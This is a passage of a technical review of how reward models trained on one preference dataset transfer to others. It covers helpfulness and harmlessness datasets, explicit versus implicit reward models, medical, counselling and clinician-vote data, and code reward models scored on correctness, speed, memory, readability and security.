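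Differences of a point or two mean little, because with 915 test pairs, chance can move an accuracy near 79% by about 2.6 points either way. Le and colleagues describe their accuracies as means over three training runs with standard deviations under 0.8 points. However, all 36 gold-label accuracies correspond to a whole number of correctly ranked test pairs. A mean of three runs would do so only about a third of the time, so these figures probably come from single runs. Most of the large gaps are still credible because they recur at a similar size on Qwen.

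### Splitting the loss in two

Le and colleagues use the transfer gap to find out how much of a weak-to-strong model's shortfall comes from its labels. Write A(S, T) for the accuracy on target T of a gold-label model trained on source S, and W(S, T) for the accuracy of a model of the same size trained on S with a weaker model's labels. Then

A(T, T) − W(S, T) = [A(T, T) − A(S, T)] + [A(S, T) − W(S, T)].

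The first bracket is the transfer gap, which remains even with the original labels. The second is the extra loss from using weak labels. For example, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 pairs labelled by a 1-billion-parameter model scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, 18.22 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. The transfer gap accounts for 11.66 points and the weak labels for 6.56.

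Across all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the transfer gap, or the loss from training on another dataset, averages 5.22 points. Training on weak labels, which come from a much smaller model, loses a further 1.15 points on average with the simplest training method and 0.23 with the paper's own method, which keeps the model's internal representations close to their original state. The transfer gap is therefore over four times the loss from weak labels, even with the simplest training method.

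The gap averages 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones. Four negative gaps, all on PKU-SafeRLHF, lower the harmlessness average, so it doesn't mean that judgements of harm transfer well in general. Without those four, the harmlessness average is 5.9 points and the overall average is 7.4.

Larger models seem to lose a little less in transfer. The smaller models that produced the weak labels (1 billion parameters for Llama, 1.7 billion for Qwen) were also trained on original labels, and their transfer gaps average 6.6 points. Most of the difference is on UltraFeedback, where the average gap is 9.6 points for the small models and 4.4 for the large ones, compared with 6.0 and 5.4 on the other five datasets. Some of this difference may come from extra data, because the small models trained on only half of each training set and the paper doesn't say how much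 of each set the large gold-label models used.

### Transfer depends on the direction

The table below gives the transfer gap in both directions for each pair of datasets. The gap is negative where the reward model trained on the other dataset beat the one trained on the dataset being tested.

| A and B | A to B, Llama | B to A, Llama | A to B, Qwen | B to A, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful | 11.7 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
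| HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF | −3.4 | 7.7 | −5.2 | 8.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless and RAIL | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL | 9.9 | −7.2 | 10.5 | −7.3 |

HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful transfer about equally badly to each other, but most other pairs transfer better in one direction than the other. A model trained on either human-labelled helpfulness dataset loses 2 to 6 points on UltraFeedback, while a model trained on UltraFeedback loses 8 to 10 on those datasets. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback covers a broad mix of prompts and has a single, fairly consistent judge, so general answer quality predicts its labels well. Labels in the human-labelled datasets may depend more on their annotators' habits.

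Transfer is most asymmetric between PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. On Llama, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scores 9.9 points lower on RAIL than the model trained on RAIL. But the RAIL-trained model also scores higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 96.5% compared to 89.3% for the PKU-trained model, a difference of 7.2 points. The Qwen results on PKU-SafeRLHF are similar, with 95.3% for the RAIL-trained model and 88.1% for the PKU-trained one.

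Similarity between two datasets cannot explain this asymmetry by itself, because it is the same in both directions. It may still explain why Anthropic Harmless and RAIL transfer fairly well to each other. Their prompts average 149 and 137 tokens, and their preferred answers average 38 and 47. PKU-SafeRLHF has much shorter prompts, averaging 61 tokens, and longer preferred answers, averaging 82.

### Why another dataset can beat the home one

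The RAIL result is surprising because training and testing on the same dataset has every obvious advantage, including the same kinds of prompts, answer sources and labelling rules. The usual possible explanations are wrong labels, easy test pairs and the amount of data.

Random errors in the test labels can't be the cause. Suppose a fraction ε of the test labels is flipped at random. A model that agrees with the correct labels at rate a will then agree with the flawed ones at rate

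a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = a − ε(2a − 1).

Subtracting this expression for two models shows that label errors multiply the gap between their accuracies by 1 − 2ε, so the gap shrinks but can't reverse unless more than half of the labels are wrong. This matters more for Anthropic Helpful, which has low home accuracy despite having the largest training set of the six. If a fifth of its test labels were random errors, the measured gap of 11.7 points would correspond to a true gap of about 19.

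The 96.5% score also suggests that the PKU test labels can't be very erratic, because a model that never saw PKU data can predict nearly all of them. The test pairs are evidently easy. Ji and colleagues selected answers that differed, and the contrast between a safe and a harmful answer is often plain. This explains why models trained on other datasets do well, but not why the model trained on PKU data did worse on the same test.

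Dataset size doesn't explain why training on RAIL beats training on PKU-SafeRLHF when both are tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets, with less than a third as many training pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF. Anthropic Harmless is larger than PKU-SafeRLHF, and training on it also gives better results on that test, by 3.4 points with Llama and 5.2 with Qwen.

A flaw in the PKU training pairs, or in how the models learned from them, fits the results better. The PKU-trained model is also the weakest on the other two harmlessness datasets, so its poor performance isn't confined to one test. Llama models trained on a weaker model's labels for PKU pairs scored 90.8% to 93.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the method, and all of them beat the model trained on the original labels. The small model that supplied most of those labels had scored only 85.9%. Its labels are probabilities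 that follow broad patterns, so they may smooth over errors in the original labels that a large model would memorise.

These results could be due to wrong labels or to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of correctly labelled training pairs. Le and colleagues trained every model for three passes through its data at the same learning rate, without tuning the rate for each dataset. Relabelling a sample of the PKU training pairs by hand would help separate the two explanations, as would training with a single pass.

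The gap compares a model trained on another dataset with one particular model trained on the home dataset, so a poorly trained home model makes transfer look better than it is. A negative gap, whatever its cause, therefore doesn't show that RAIL captures PKU's standard better than PKU's own annotators do.

### Separating the causes

The six datasets differ in size and label quality, as well as in the properties that Le and colleagues concede they can't separate. The two biggest helpfulness gaps involve HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, which differ in model age, answer length, annotator screening and number of pairs. Any of these differences could account for much of the 12 points.

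*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that held dataset size fixed, using 10,000 pairs each from Anthropic's data, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and Stanford's Reddit-based dataset. Each reward model was a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only a final scoring layer trained, and all were tested on UltraFeedback. Accuracy still differed between sources. Part of the difference came from how far apart a model had learned to score preferred and rejected answers, and part from how well its training pairs covered the kinds of comparison in the test. A large dataset can therefore transfer badly if few of its pairs resemble the ones that matter in the target domain.

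Other grids suggest that the PKU result is unusual. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares models trained on Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback and Skywork (a collection of selected preference pairs), and the model trained on the same source as the test data usually wins. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports a near-exception among versions of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B trained on different datasets. The version trained on UltraFeedback ranked 74.4% of Arena users' choices correctly, about level with the version trained on Arena votes (74.1%). Dataset size is a plausible explanation, since the paper lists 340,000 pairs for UltraFeedback and 22,000 for Arena. On Anthropic's data, however, the UltraFeedback version scored 12.4 points lower than the version trained on that data.

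Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show whether a transfer gap matters in use, and Le and colleagues tested this only on a small scale. They had Llama reward models pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. These models were trained on weak labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer with gold labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. The latter two trailed by 8.4 and 9.4 points, somewhat more than their gaps of 6.8 and 6.1 points in pairwise accuracy, and their ranking reversed.

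### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a model computes its scores also affects transfer. All the models above have a separate scoring layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, dispenses with it and trains the policy itself on the preference pairs. The trained policy π still implies a score for every answer,

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the policy before training and β is a fixed constant. An answer scores high if training made the policy more likely to write it. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and one with its own scoring layer an explicit reward model.

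Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models in 2024. They trained both kinds on Anthropic's data, Arena votes or UltraFeedback, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each on data from the same source and on five other datasets. On data from the same source, the two kinds did about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other five datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 95% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

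Lin and colleagues also varied one property at a time, which Le and colleagues' design doesn't allow. To change only the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. To change only the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had newer Llama models write fresh answers for GPT-4 to compare. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

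In later work, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) narrow this finding by tracing the difference to what the two kinds of score depend on. An explicit model scores an answer from the language model's internal representation, which tends to be similar for two answers with the same meaning. An implicit score depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens, so training that raises it for one answer can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

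Another proposed explanation was that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), although it couldn't produce a single valid route itself. A model can therefore judge answers well without being able to write them.

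Razin and colleagues then trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit models did better when the test answers were paraphrases or translations of UltraFeedback answers. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The weakness that Lin and colleagues found in implicit models in 2024 therefore seems to involve new wording more than new subjects.

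## Medical and counselling preferences added to general ones

Le and colleagues trained each reward model on a single dataset. Developers with few specialist comparisons can instead train on specialist and general pairs together. A 2024 medical study and a 2025 counselling study both did this, and the counselling study also compared different mixtures while keeping the total number of pairs fixed.

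### UltraMedical's mixed reward model

For *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gathered answers from eight language models to about 100,000 medical prompts, including exam questions, questions about research papers and open-ended requests. GPT-4 scored the answers. Eight answers to one prompt can form 28 pairs, and the team kept the pairs in which the two scores differed, about 1.8 million in all.

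Experts checked only the test set. Three people with at least three years of biomedical research experience judged 1,000 held-out pairs, using academic search engines to verify claims. They were told not to prefer an answer for its length. The team kept 777 pairs on which at least two experts agreed. The experts had overruled GPT-4 on 163 of these (21%), so the training labels probably contain many errors too, although the test set deliberately includes difficult pairs.

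Those 163 pairs form the "human" part of the test. The "easy" pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of weaker models, the "hard" pairs contain answers with close scores, and the "length" pairs contain answers of equal length.

The team trained UltraMedRM-8B, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the medical pairs plus general preference data on chat, safety and reasoning. The table compares its pairwise accuracy, in per cent, with that of four general models. One of these, PairRM, reads both answers at once instead of scoring each separately, so it is not strictly a reward model.

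| Model | Easy | Hard | Human | Length | Medical average | RewardBench reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 90.3 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 67.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 89.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 92.9 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 90.6 | 85.3 |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 95.8 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 78.5 | 94.7 | 87.1 |
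| UltraMedRM-8B | 94.1 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 85.5 |

UltraMedRM leads on the medical test. It ranked about 14 more of the 777 pairs correctly than PairRM did, and the length pairs, in which both answers are equally long, account for 12 of those. A model can't use length to rank these pairs, so the medical training may have taught UltraMedRM to judge content.

Another possible explanation is that UltraMedRM learned to recognise Llama 3 70B's writing. In the length pairs, Llama 3 70B wrote the preferred answer and Llama 3 8B the rejected one. Both models also supplied answers for the training pairs, where the larger one's answers were presumably preferred most of the time.

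A perfect copy of GPT-4's judgements would rank all the human pairs wrongly, yet UltraMedRM, whose medical training labels came from GPT-4, ranked 77.3% of them correctly. GPT-4's mistakes on these pairs must be mostly erratic, so that a model trained on many of its labels learns the broad pattern rather than the individual errors. The general models also ranked 69% to 75% of these pairs correctly.

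On RewardBench, UltraMedRM scored highest of the five on safety and difficult chat questions, but lower than three of the general models on reasoning. The added reasoning pairs didn't prevent this, perhaps because the medical pairs far outnumbered them.

The medical reward model, UltraMedRM, also chose better answers to medical exam questions than a general reward model did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 68.6% on a set of medical benchmarks when it gave its single most likely answer. When the general reward model chose among several sampled answers, the average fell to 62.9%, whereas UltraMedRM raised it to 71.4%. UltraMedRM beat the general reward model in all 14 such comparisons, though by less than two points when the model writing the answers had medical training. A majority vote among the sampled answers did about as well as UltraMedRM for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and better for all six medically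 trained 70-billion-parameter models.

### The missing medical-only model

These results show that a reward model with medical training can beat general ones in medicine. They don't show whether the general pairs helped, because Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model only on the medical and general pairs together, not on either set alone.

Eurus-RM-7B is a rough substitute for the general-only model. It comes from the paper that introduced UltraInteract, the source of UltraMedical's reasoning pairs, so it was probably trained on much of the same general data. It scored 4.6 points lower than UltraMedRM on the medical test, but the two have different underlying language models, which could explain part of the difference.

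The team did compare medical and mixed data when training policies. With medical data alone, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 75.2% on medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on example answers and 76.6% after DPO. With general data added at both stages, it averaged 75.9% and 77.3%. The mixed-data policy was therefore already 0.7 points ahead before training on preference pairs, and DPO added 1.4 points in both cases. The 70-billion-parameter policies both finished at 85.6%. The general preference pairs therefore made little visible difference to medical performance.

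The closest result for reward models trained only on medical data came two years later. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) relabelled the UltraMedical pairs using four different sets of written criteria and trained Qwen3-8B on each version, apparently without general pairs. The four models scored between 79.0% and 81.9% on the UltraMedical test. The paper compares them with 80.53% for the original labels, but this matches UltraMedRM's score to two decimal places, so it is probably the mixed model's result rather than a new medical-only run.

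A reward model can thus reach about 80% on this test without general preference data. But Qwen3-8B is newer than Llama 3, and the labels had changed, so either difference could have made up for the lack of general pairs. Testing this properly would require training the same language model on the same medical labels, with and without the general pairs.

### Counselling pairs under a fixed budget

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, came closer to such a test. They collected about 26,000 messages of the kind clients bring to counselling and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each message as a therapist. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, such as empathy, clarity and support for the client's autonomy. Experts in social work and psychiatry had helped write the principles.

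Two replies became a training pair if their average ratings differed by at least one point. The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, has 34,329 training pairs and 2,324 test pairs. Each test pair consists of the best and worst of the four replies, which makes the test fairly easy.

Two professional therapists judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% and with GPT-4o's labels on 88.5% on average. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the counselling pairs matched GPT-4o's ratings on 97.8% of the test set, a higher rate than the therapists', but it probably agrees with therapists on closer to 88%.

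General reward models varied widely on the same test. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked highly on RewardBench, got only 57.9%. A model of the same size that the authors trained on HelpSteer2 got 81.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training, got 80.1% when asked which reply was better. How well general preferences transfer to counselling evidently depends heavily on which general dataset a developer uses.

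The fixed-budget comparison used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 10,000 pairs from PsyCoPref, 10,000 from HelpSteer2, or 5,000 from each. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Counselling test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3 | 74.5 |
| 5,000 counselling and 5,000 HelpSteer2 | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| 10,000 HelpSteer2 | 85.5 | 88.8 |

The transfer gap from HelpSteer2 to counselling is 10.8 points. If GPT-4o's disagreements with the therapists are random, the gap would be about 8 points when measured against the therapists' own choices. Transfer is poor in the other direction, where a model trained only on counselling pairs scores 14.3 points below the HelpSteer2 model on RewardBench.

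The counselling-only model was also overconfident on general answers. Its predicted probabilities on RewardBench differed from its accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on average, compared with less than 4 for the other two models. This matters mainly for policy training, which depends on the size of the score gaps.

The model trained on the mixture scored nearly as well on each test as a model trained only on the matching source. Replacing half the counselling pairs with general ones lowered the counselling score by 0.5 points and raised the RewardBench score by 15.1. Replacing half the general pairs with counselling ones raised the counselling score by 10.3 points and did not lower the RewardBench score. This is a strong case for mixing when a developer has a fixed budget, at least when the two standards are compatible enough that learning one does not make the model worse at the other.

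### Did counselling data improve general judgement?

Zhang, Eack and Chen make the bolder claim that the counselling pairs improve performance on general tests. Their evidence in the fixed-budget comparison is a rise from 88.8% to 89.6% on RewardBench, which is smaller than the variation between their own experiments. In a separate comparison without the 10,000-pair limit, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 86.6%, 2.2 points below its counterpart in the fixed-budget comparison. Adding all the counselling pairs there raised the score to 87.2%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained more, from 83.6% to 86.1%, but it had also seen several times as much data.

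The comparison also lacks a model trained on 5,000 HelpSteer2 pairs alone. If that model scored about 89%, neither the counselling pairs nor the second 5,000 HelpSteer2 pairs would have improved general judgement.

The authors suggest that counselling data could help a reward model better recognise risk and emotional depth. When a user asks how to remove a spouse's appendix at home, the model without counselling data often prefers an answer that complies, while the model with it prefers a firm but empathetic refusal. For a request to expand the sentence "It changed my life", the model with counselling data prefers a sincere, reflective passage to a generic one.

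Both mechanisms are plausible, but the only evidence for them is these two example prompts. A reward model that had only learned to prefer a warm tone would make the same choices. If the explanation is right, the gains should appear in RewardBench's safety and chat categories but not in reasoning, which scores by category would easily show. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be another useful test, because a preference for gentle refusals would lower accuracy on them.

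The counselling pairs also seem to have given the reward model at least one unwanted bias, toward long replies. The authors used the model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4o chose that policy's replies over its own 87% of the time. When both had to write replies of similar length, the figure fell to 77%. Therapists also preferred the trained policy's replies overall, but found them less clear than GPT-4o's when length was unrestricted. Clarity and concision form one of the seven principles, but the ratings are averaged, so a long reply's added empathy and detail can offset its poor concision.

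### What decides a clinician's vote

Both datasets rely mainly on AI labels. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert votes would provide a cleaner standard. They used data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare anonymous answers to clinical questions. The data include 26,804 votes from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. This let the researchers compare each vote with the same person's ratings.

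For about 5,000 votes with complete ratings, they used three groups of features to predict which answer won. The "safety" group contains the clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harmlessness. The "surface" group contains the answer's length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. The third group records whether an answer refuses the request or refers the patient elsewhere.

They fitted a separate logistic regression to each group and measured its fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for safety, 0.588 for surface qualities and almost zero for refusal or referral. The paper's headline result comes from scaling these figures to add up to 100%. In the version based on 5,146 comparisons, surface qualities account for 51.7% of explained preference, and accuracy and harmlessness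 account for 48.3%.

The features in this calculation overlap heavily. A regression with all of them together reaches only 0.731, far below the sum of the separate figures, because accurate answers also tend to get high ratings for clarity and completeness. Surface features add 0.180 to what accuracy and harmlessness already explain, and accuracy and harmlessness add 0.143 to what surface features explain. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either group. The headline split therefore can't show that clinicians care slightly more about presentation than about safety.

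The clinicians look better when their votes are compared directly with their ratings. They chose the answer they had rated as less accurate in only 2.1% of votes, and the one they had rated as more accurate in 61.0%. In the other 36.9%, the two answers had the same accuracy rating. So when the accuracy ratings differed, clinicians voted for the higher-rated answer about 97% of the time. The corresponding figure for harmlessness is 93%. These figures may overstate how well the votes track accuracy and harmlessness, since a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

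Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on the votes without a safety advantage. The chosen answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of votes and no less harmful in 46%. But most of these are ties, and voters have to choose between equally accurate answers on some other basis. Ties seem to be common in medicine. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they judged.

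A reward model trained on expert votes will therefore learn a lot about qualities other than correctness. Whether this is a flaw depends on what those qualities are.

### Length, detail and completeness

Wu and colleagues concluded that length alone doesn't explain clinicians' choices in the MedArena votes. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. The team extended the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts wins from the overall strength of the two AI models, to include differences in length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. Length then had a small coefficient of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.32. Bold text significantly raised an answer's chances of winning, while lists lowered them.

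This doesn't rule out a preference for length. The interval allows for a moderate effect, and the analysis counts each AI model's typical style as part of its overall strength. If clinicians favour a model because it usually writes long answers, most of that effect will appear as model strength rather than length.

The MedArena and MOOVE results are compatible because they measure different things. Preferred answers were longer in both datasets. Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of length after accounting for formatting and for which model wrote the answer. Elhassan and colleagues measured how well length, clarity and completeness together predict votes, without adjusting for the model. The three MOOVE features could predict votes well even if length contributed almost nothing, because the clinicians who cast the votes also rated clarity and completeness.

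Completeness is the more doubtful of those two ratings. An answer about a new painkiller that leaves out a dangerous interaction is incomplete and could injure someone. Elhassan and colleagues list omitted warning signs among the errors that can cause serious harm. Geng and colleagues treat completeness as part of core clinical proficiency, and it makes up 30.5% of their assessment criteria, slightly more than accuracy at 28.3%.

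However, a hurried clinician may judge completeness by how much an answer appears to cover, and a long list of unlikely diagnoses can look thorough without helping anyone. Completeness ratings probably reflect both this appearance and real substance, so it seems wrong to count them entirely as surface. Moving even part of them to the safety group could easily reverse the split of 51.7 to 48.3. Reporting results for length, clarity and completeness separately would show how much the split depends on this choice.

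Clarity can also be part of an answer's substance, because a letter that a patient can't follow fails at its purpose, however accurate it is. On MedArena, clarity and presentation made up 60% of the reasons clinicians gave for their choices on patient communication, while depth and detail made up 75% for clinical documentation. Only 153 votes came with a reason, so each percentage is based on few cases.

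Collecting separate judgements and combining them by a fixed rule can keep such qualities from outweighing safety. Elhassan and colleagues reverse any vote for an answer that the same clinician rated as less accurate or more harmful. This would change at most about 6% of the votes with complete ratings. Geng and colleagues ignore overall votes and choose the answer with fewer safety violations. If the answers tie, they choose the one with the higher score for accuracy and completeness, and they consider extras such as empathy only if the answers are still tied.

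Geng and colleagues' physician-checked test also shows that general preferences transfer less well to medical safety than to proficiency or extras. PairRM, the strongest general model in the UltraMedical comparison, agreed with the physicians on 79.4% of comparisons about proficiency and 81.7% of those about extras, but on only 60.4% of those about safety. The safety figure comes from 230 pairs and could be off by about six points, but the gap is much larger than that. Medical specialisation doesn't guarantee better results, since a smaller medical model, with 3 billion parameters, scored only 53.0%. Geng and colleagues' own reward model reached 87.4%, but it had the advantage of training on pairs labelled by the same method and learning to judge one named criterion at a time.

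## Code, mathematics and other fields with checkable answers

Programmers can check some preference labels by running the code, which shows whether a program passes its tests and which of two versions finishes sooner. Mathematics problems also have answers that people can check. This makes it easier to tell whether a reward model scores good work highly than it is in medicine, where preference labels depend on experts who often disagree. However, code also has qualities, such as readability, that tests can't measure.

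### Five standards for the same code

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces a test of about 8,900 preference pairs in eight programming languages. Each pair concerns one of five criteria: functional correctness (whether the program does what the prompt asks), speed, memory use, readability or security. Many pairs come from existing collections of buggy and repaired programs, or slow and fast ones. Others come from GitHub, a site where developers store code and record changes to it. For these, the team looked for accepted changes to a single file, kept those that several language models agreed had one clear purpose, and treated the later version as preferred. A language model then wrote a prompt that either version could plausibly answer.

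The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for six existing reward models and for Themis-RM-8B, one of the models that the team trained.

| Model | Main training | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | General | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| WorldPM-72B (RLHFlow version) | Forum votes, then general | 86.0 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
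| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | General | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Mathematics | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | Code | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Code | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | General, then code | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Paul and colleagues say existing reward models are largely unusable for judging anything other than correctness, and are often no better than random. That description fits the mathematics models and the weaker code models, but the better general models correctly rank 65% to 78% of the pairs that test other qualities.

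Existing reward models for code have no clear advantage over general ones, even on code. Two models in the test appear from their names to be versions of the general model InternLM2-7B-Reward with further training on 100,000 code or mathematics pairs. The code version gained half a point on correctness and lost one to three points on each of the other four criteria. These losses are small, but they suggest that training on code pairs chosen for correctness doesn't help a model judge the other criteria.

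High scores on correctness can also be misleading. AceMath-72B-RM ranks 99.2% of pairs correctly on HumanEvalPack, a set of short exercises with inserted bugs, but only 58.1% on bug fixes from GitHub. Athene-RM-70B's accuracy falls from 98.9% to 79.9%. Mathematics training seems to help with self-contained exercises and much less with ordinary software.

Themis-RM's lead is partly due to training on data similar to the test data. Its training pairs include GitHub changes collected in the same way as those in the test, though from other projects and earlier dates. They also include the training portions of two speed tests, Pie4Perf and ECCO. Themis-RM-8B beats Athene-RM-70B by 19 and 20 points on those two tests, but by only 8 on EvalPerf, a speed test that isn't among its listed training sources.

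Code training can make a reward model harder to fool, a benefit that pairwise accuracy on correctness doesn't show. CodeScaler-8B and the Skywork model of the same size were almost level on correctness, but on pairs that researchers had edited to fool a judge, CodeScaler scored 72% to 75%, depending on the programming language, and Skywork scored 57% to 58%. High pairwise accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model can choose well from a long list. Athene-RM-70B had the highest overall pairwise accuracy of the existing models, but it scored 25% to 29% on a measure of how well it placed fully correct programs in the top ten of 40, while Skywork scored 90% to 91%.

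### What the general pairs add

Themis-RM models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and are trained in two stages. The first stage makes two passes over more than 110,000 "general" pairs, meant to teach relevance, helpfulness and harmlessness. The second makes one pass over more than 350,000 code pairs. Both stages use the Bradley–Terry loss and also train the model to predict the text of the preferred answer, much as Askell and colleagues did in 2021. The code stage adds a weak penalty on extreme scores.

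Paul and colleagues tested removing the general stage only in a model that also lacked these additions to the loss, so the fair comparison is with a model that lacks the additions but keeps the general stage. Removing that stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 87.2% to 85.1%.

Most of this benefit came from correctness, where the general stage added 3.0 points. It added 2.0 points on readability and 1.2 on security, which could be chance, and almost nothing on speed or memory. General pairs may teach a model to check whether an answer does what the prompt asks, but they rarely show which of two working programs is faster.

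The first stage is also less general than its name suggests. The datasets listed in the paper total about 100,700 pairs, of which 41,924 come from a code-search dataset, where a result that matches the query is preferred to a near miss. Another 12,139 come from technical StackExchange forums. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier stage of mixed data helps a code reward model, but it can't show how much everyday chat comparisons contribute, which could be tested by repeating it without the code-search pairs.

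### Interference between criteria and languages

The team trained separate 8-billion-parameter models on the pairs for each criterion to test whether training on one criterion helps a model judge another. In the table, rows show the training criteria, columns show the test criteria, and bold marks results for models tested on the criterion they were trained on.

| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
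|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | **90.3** | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed | 74.9 | **82.7** | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory | 70.0 | 67.8 | **83.7** | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | **71.1** | 67.7 |
| Security | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | **87.3** |
| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

The transfer gap from correctness to speed is 23.9 points, although both sets of pairs consist of code. On StackExchange, switching from mathematics votes to programming votes made little difference. Changing what counts as better can evidently hurt transfer more than changing the subject.

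Paul and colleagues report that correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the other criteria transfer to correctness. Their transfer gaps don't support this, because the averages are similar in both directions, at 14.5 points in one and 15.3 in the other.

The model trained on all five criteria nonetheless beat each single-criterion model on the test for that criterion, by 15 points for readability. Training on one criterion therefore seems to help with the others more than it interferes, although the combined model was also trained on far more pairs.

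Telling the model which criterion to apply is part of the solution. During training, about two thirds of the pairs come with an instruction that names one criterion. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 89.8% with such instructions in both training and testing, while a version trained without them scores 87.9%. If the test instruction lists all five criteria instead, the score is 88.2%, so most of the benefit depends on naming the right one.

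The team tested transfer to programming languages absent from the reward training data, using 50,000 training pairs in each run. A model trained only on Python got 86.0% on Python and 83.4% on JavaScript, but only 70% to 74% on C, C#, C++, Go and Java. Training on Java alone gave 75% to 80% on C, C#, C++ and Go. Spreading the same number of pairs over all eight languages gave 83% to 88% on every language. Shared language features may explain some of the pattern, since Python and JavaScript let a variable change type while a program runs, whereas C, C#, C++, Go and Java fix types in advance. The underlying Qwen3 model had very probably seen all eight languages before the reward training.

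### Models that score each step

Much of the research on transfer from mathematics uses process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. People or a language model can label the steps as right or wrong. Another method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer.

If p is the model's estimated probability that a step is correct and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss on that step is

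−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

A solution's score is often the lowest score among its steps. This score can determine the winner in best-of-N sampling or the weights in a vote. Suppose two solutions with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 give the answer 12, and one with a score of 0.9 gives 15. A plain majority vote returns 12, while a weighted vote returns 15.

Step-level labels are judgements of correctness, not preferences. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on who reads it, so the source and target domains share a standard, and any loss in transfer comes from unfamiliar material or flawed labels. Results for step-level models can show whether skill at finding errors carries over to another field, but not whether people in that field like the same answers.

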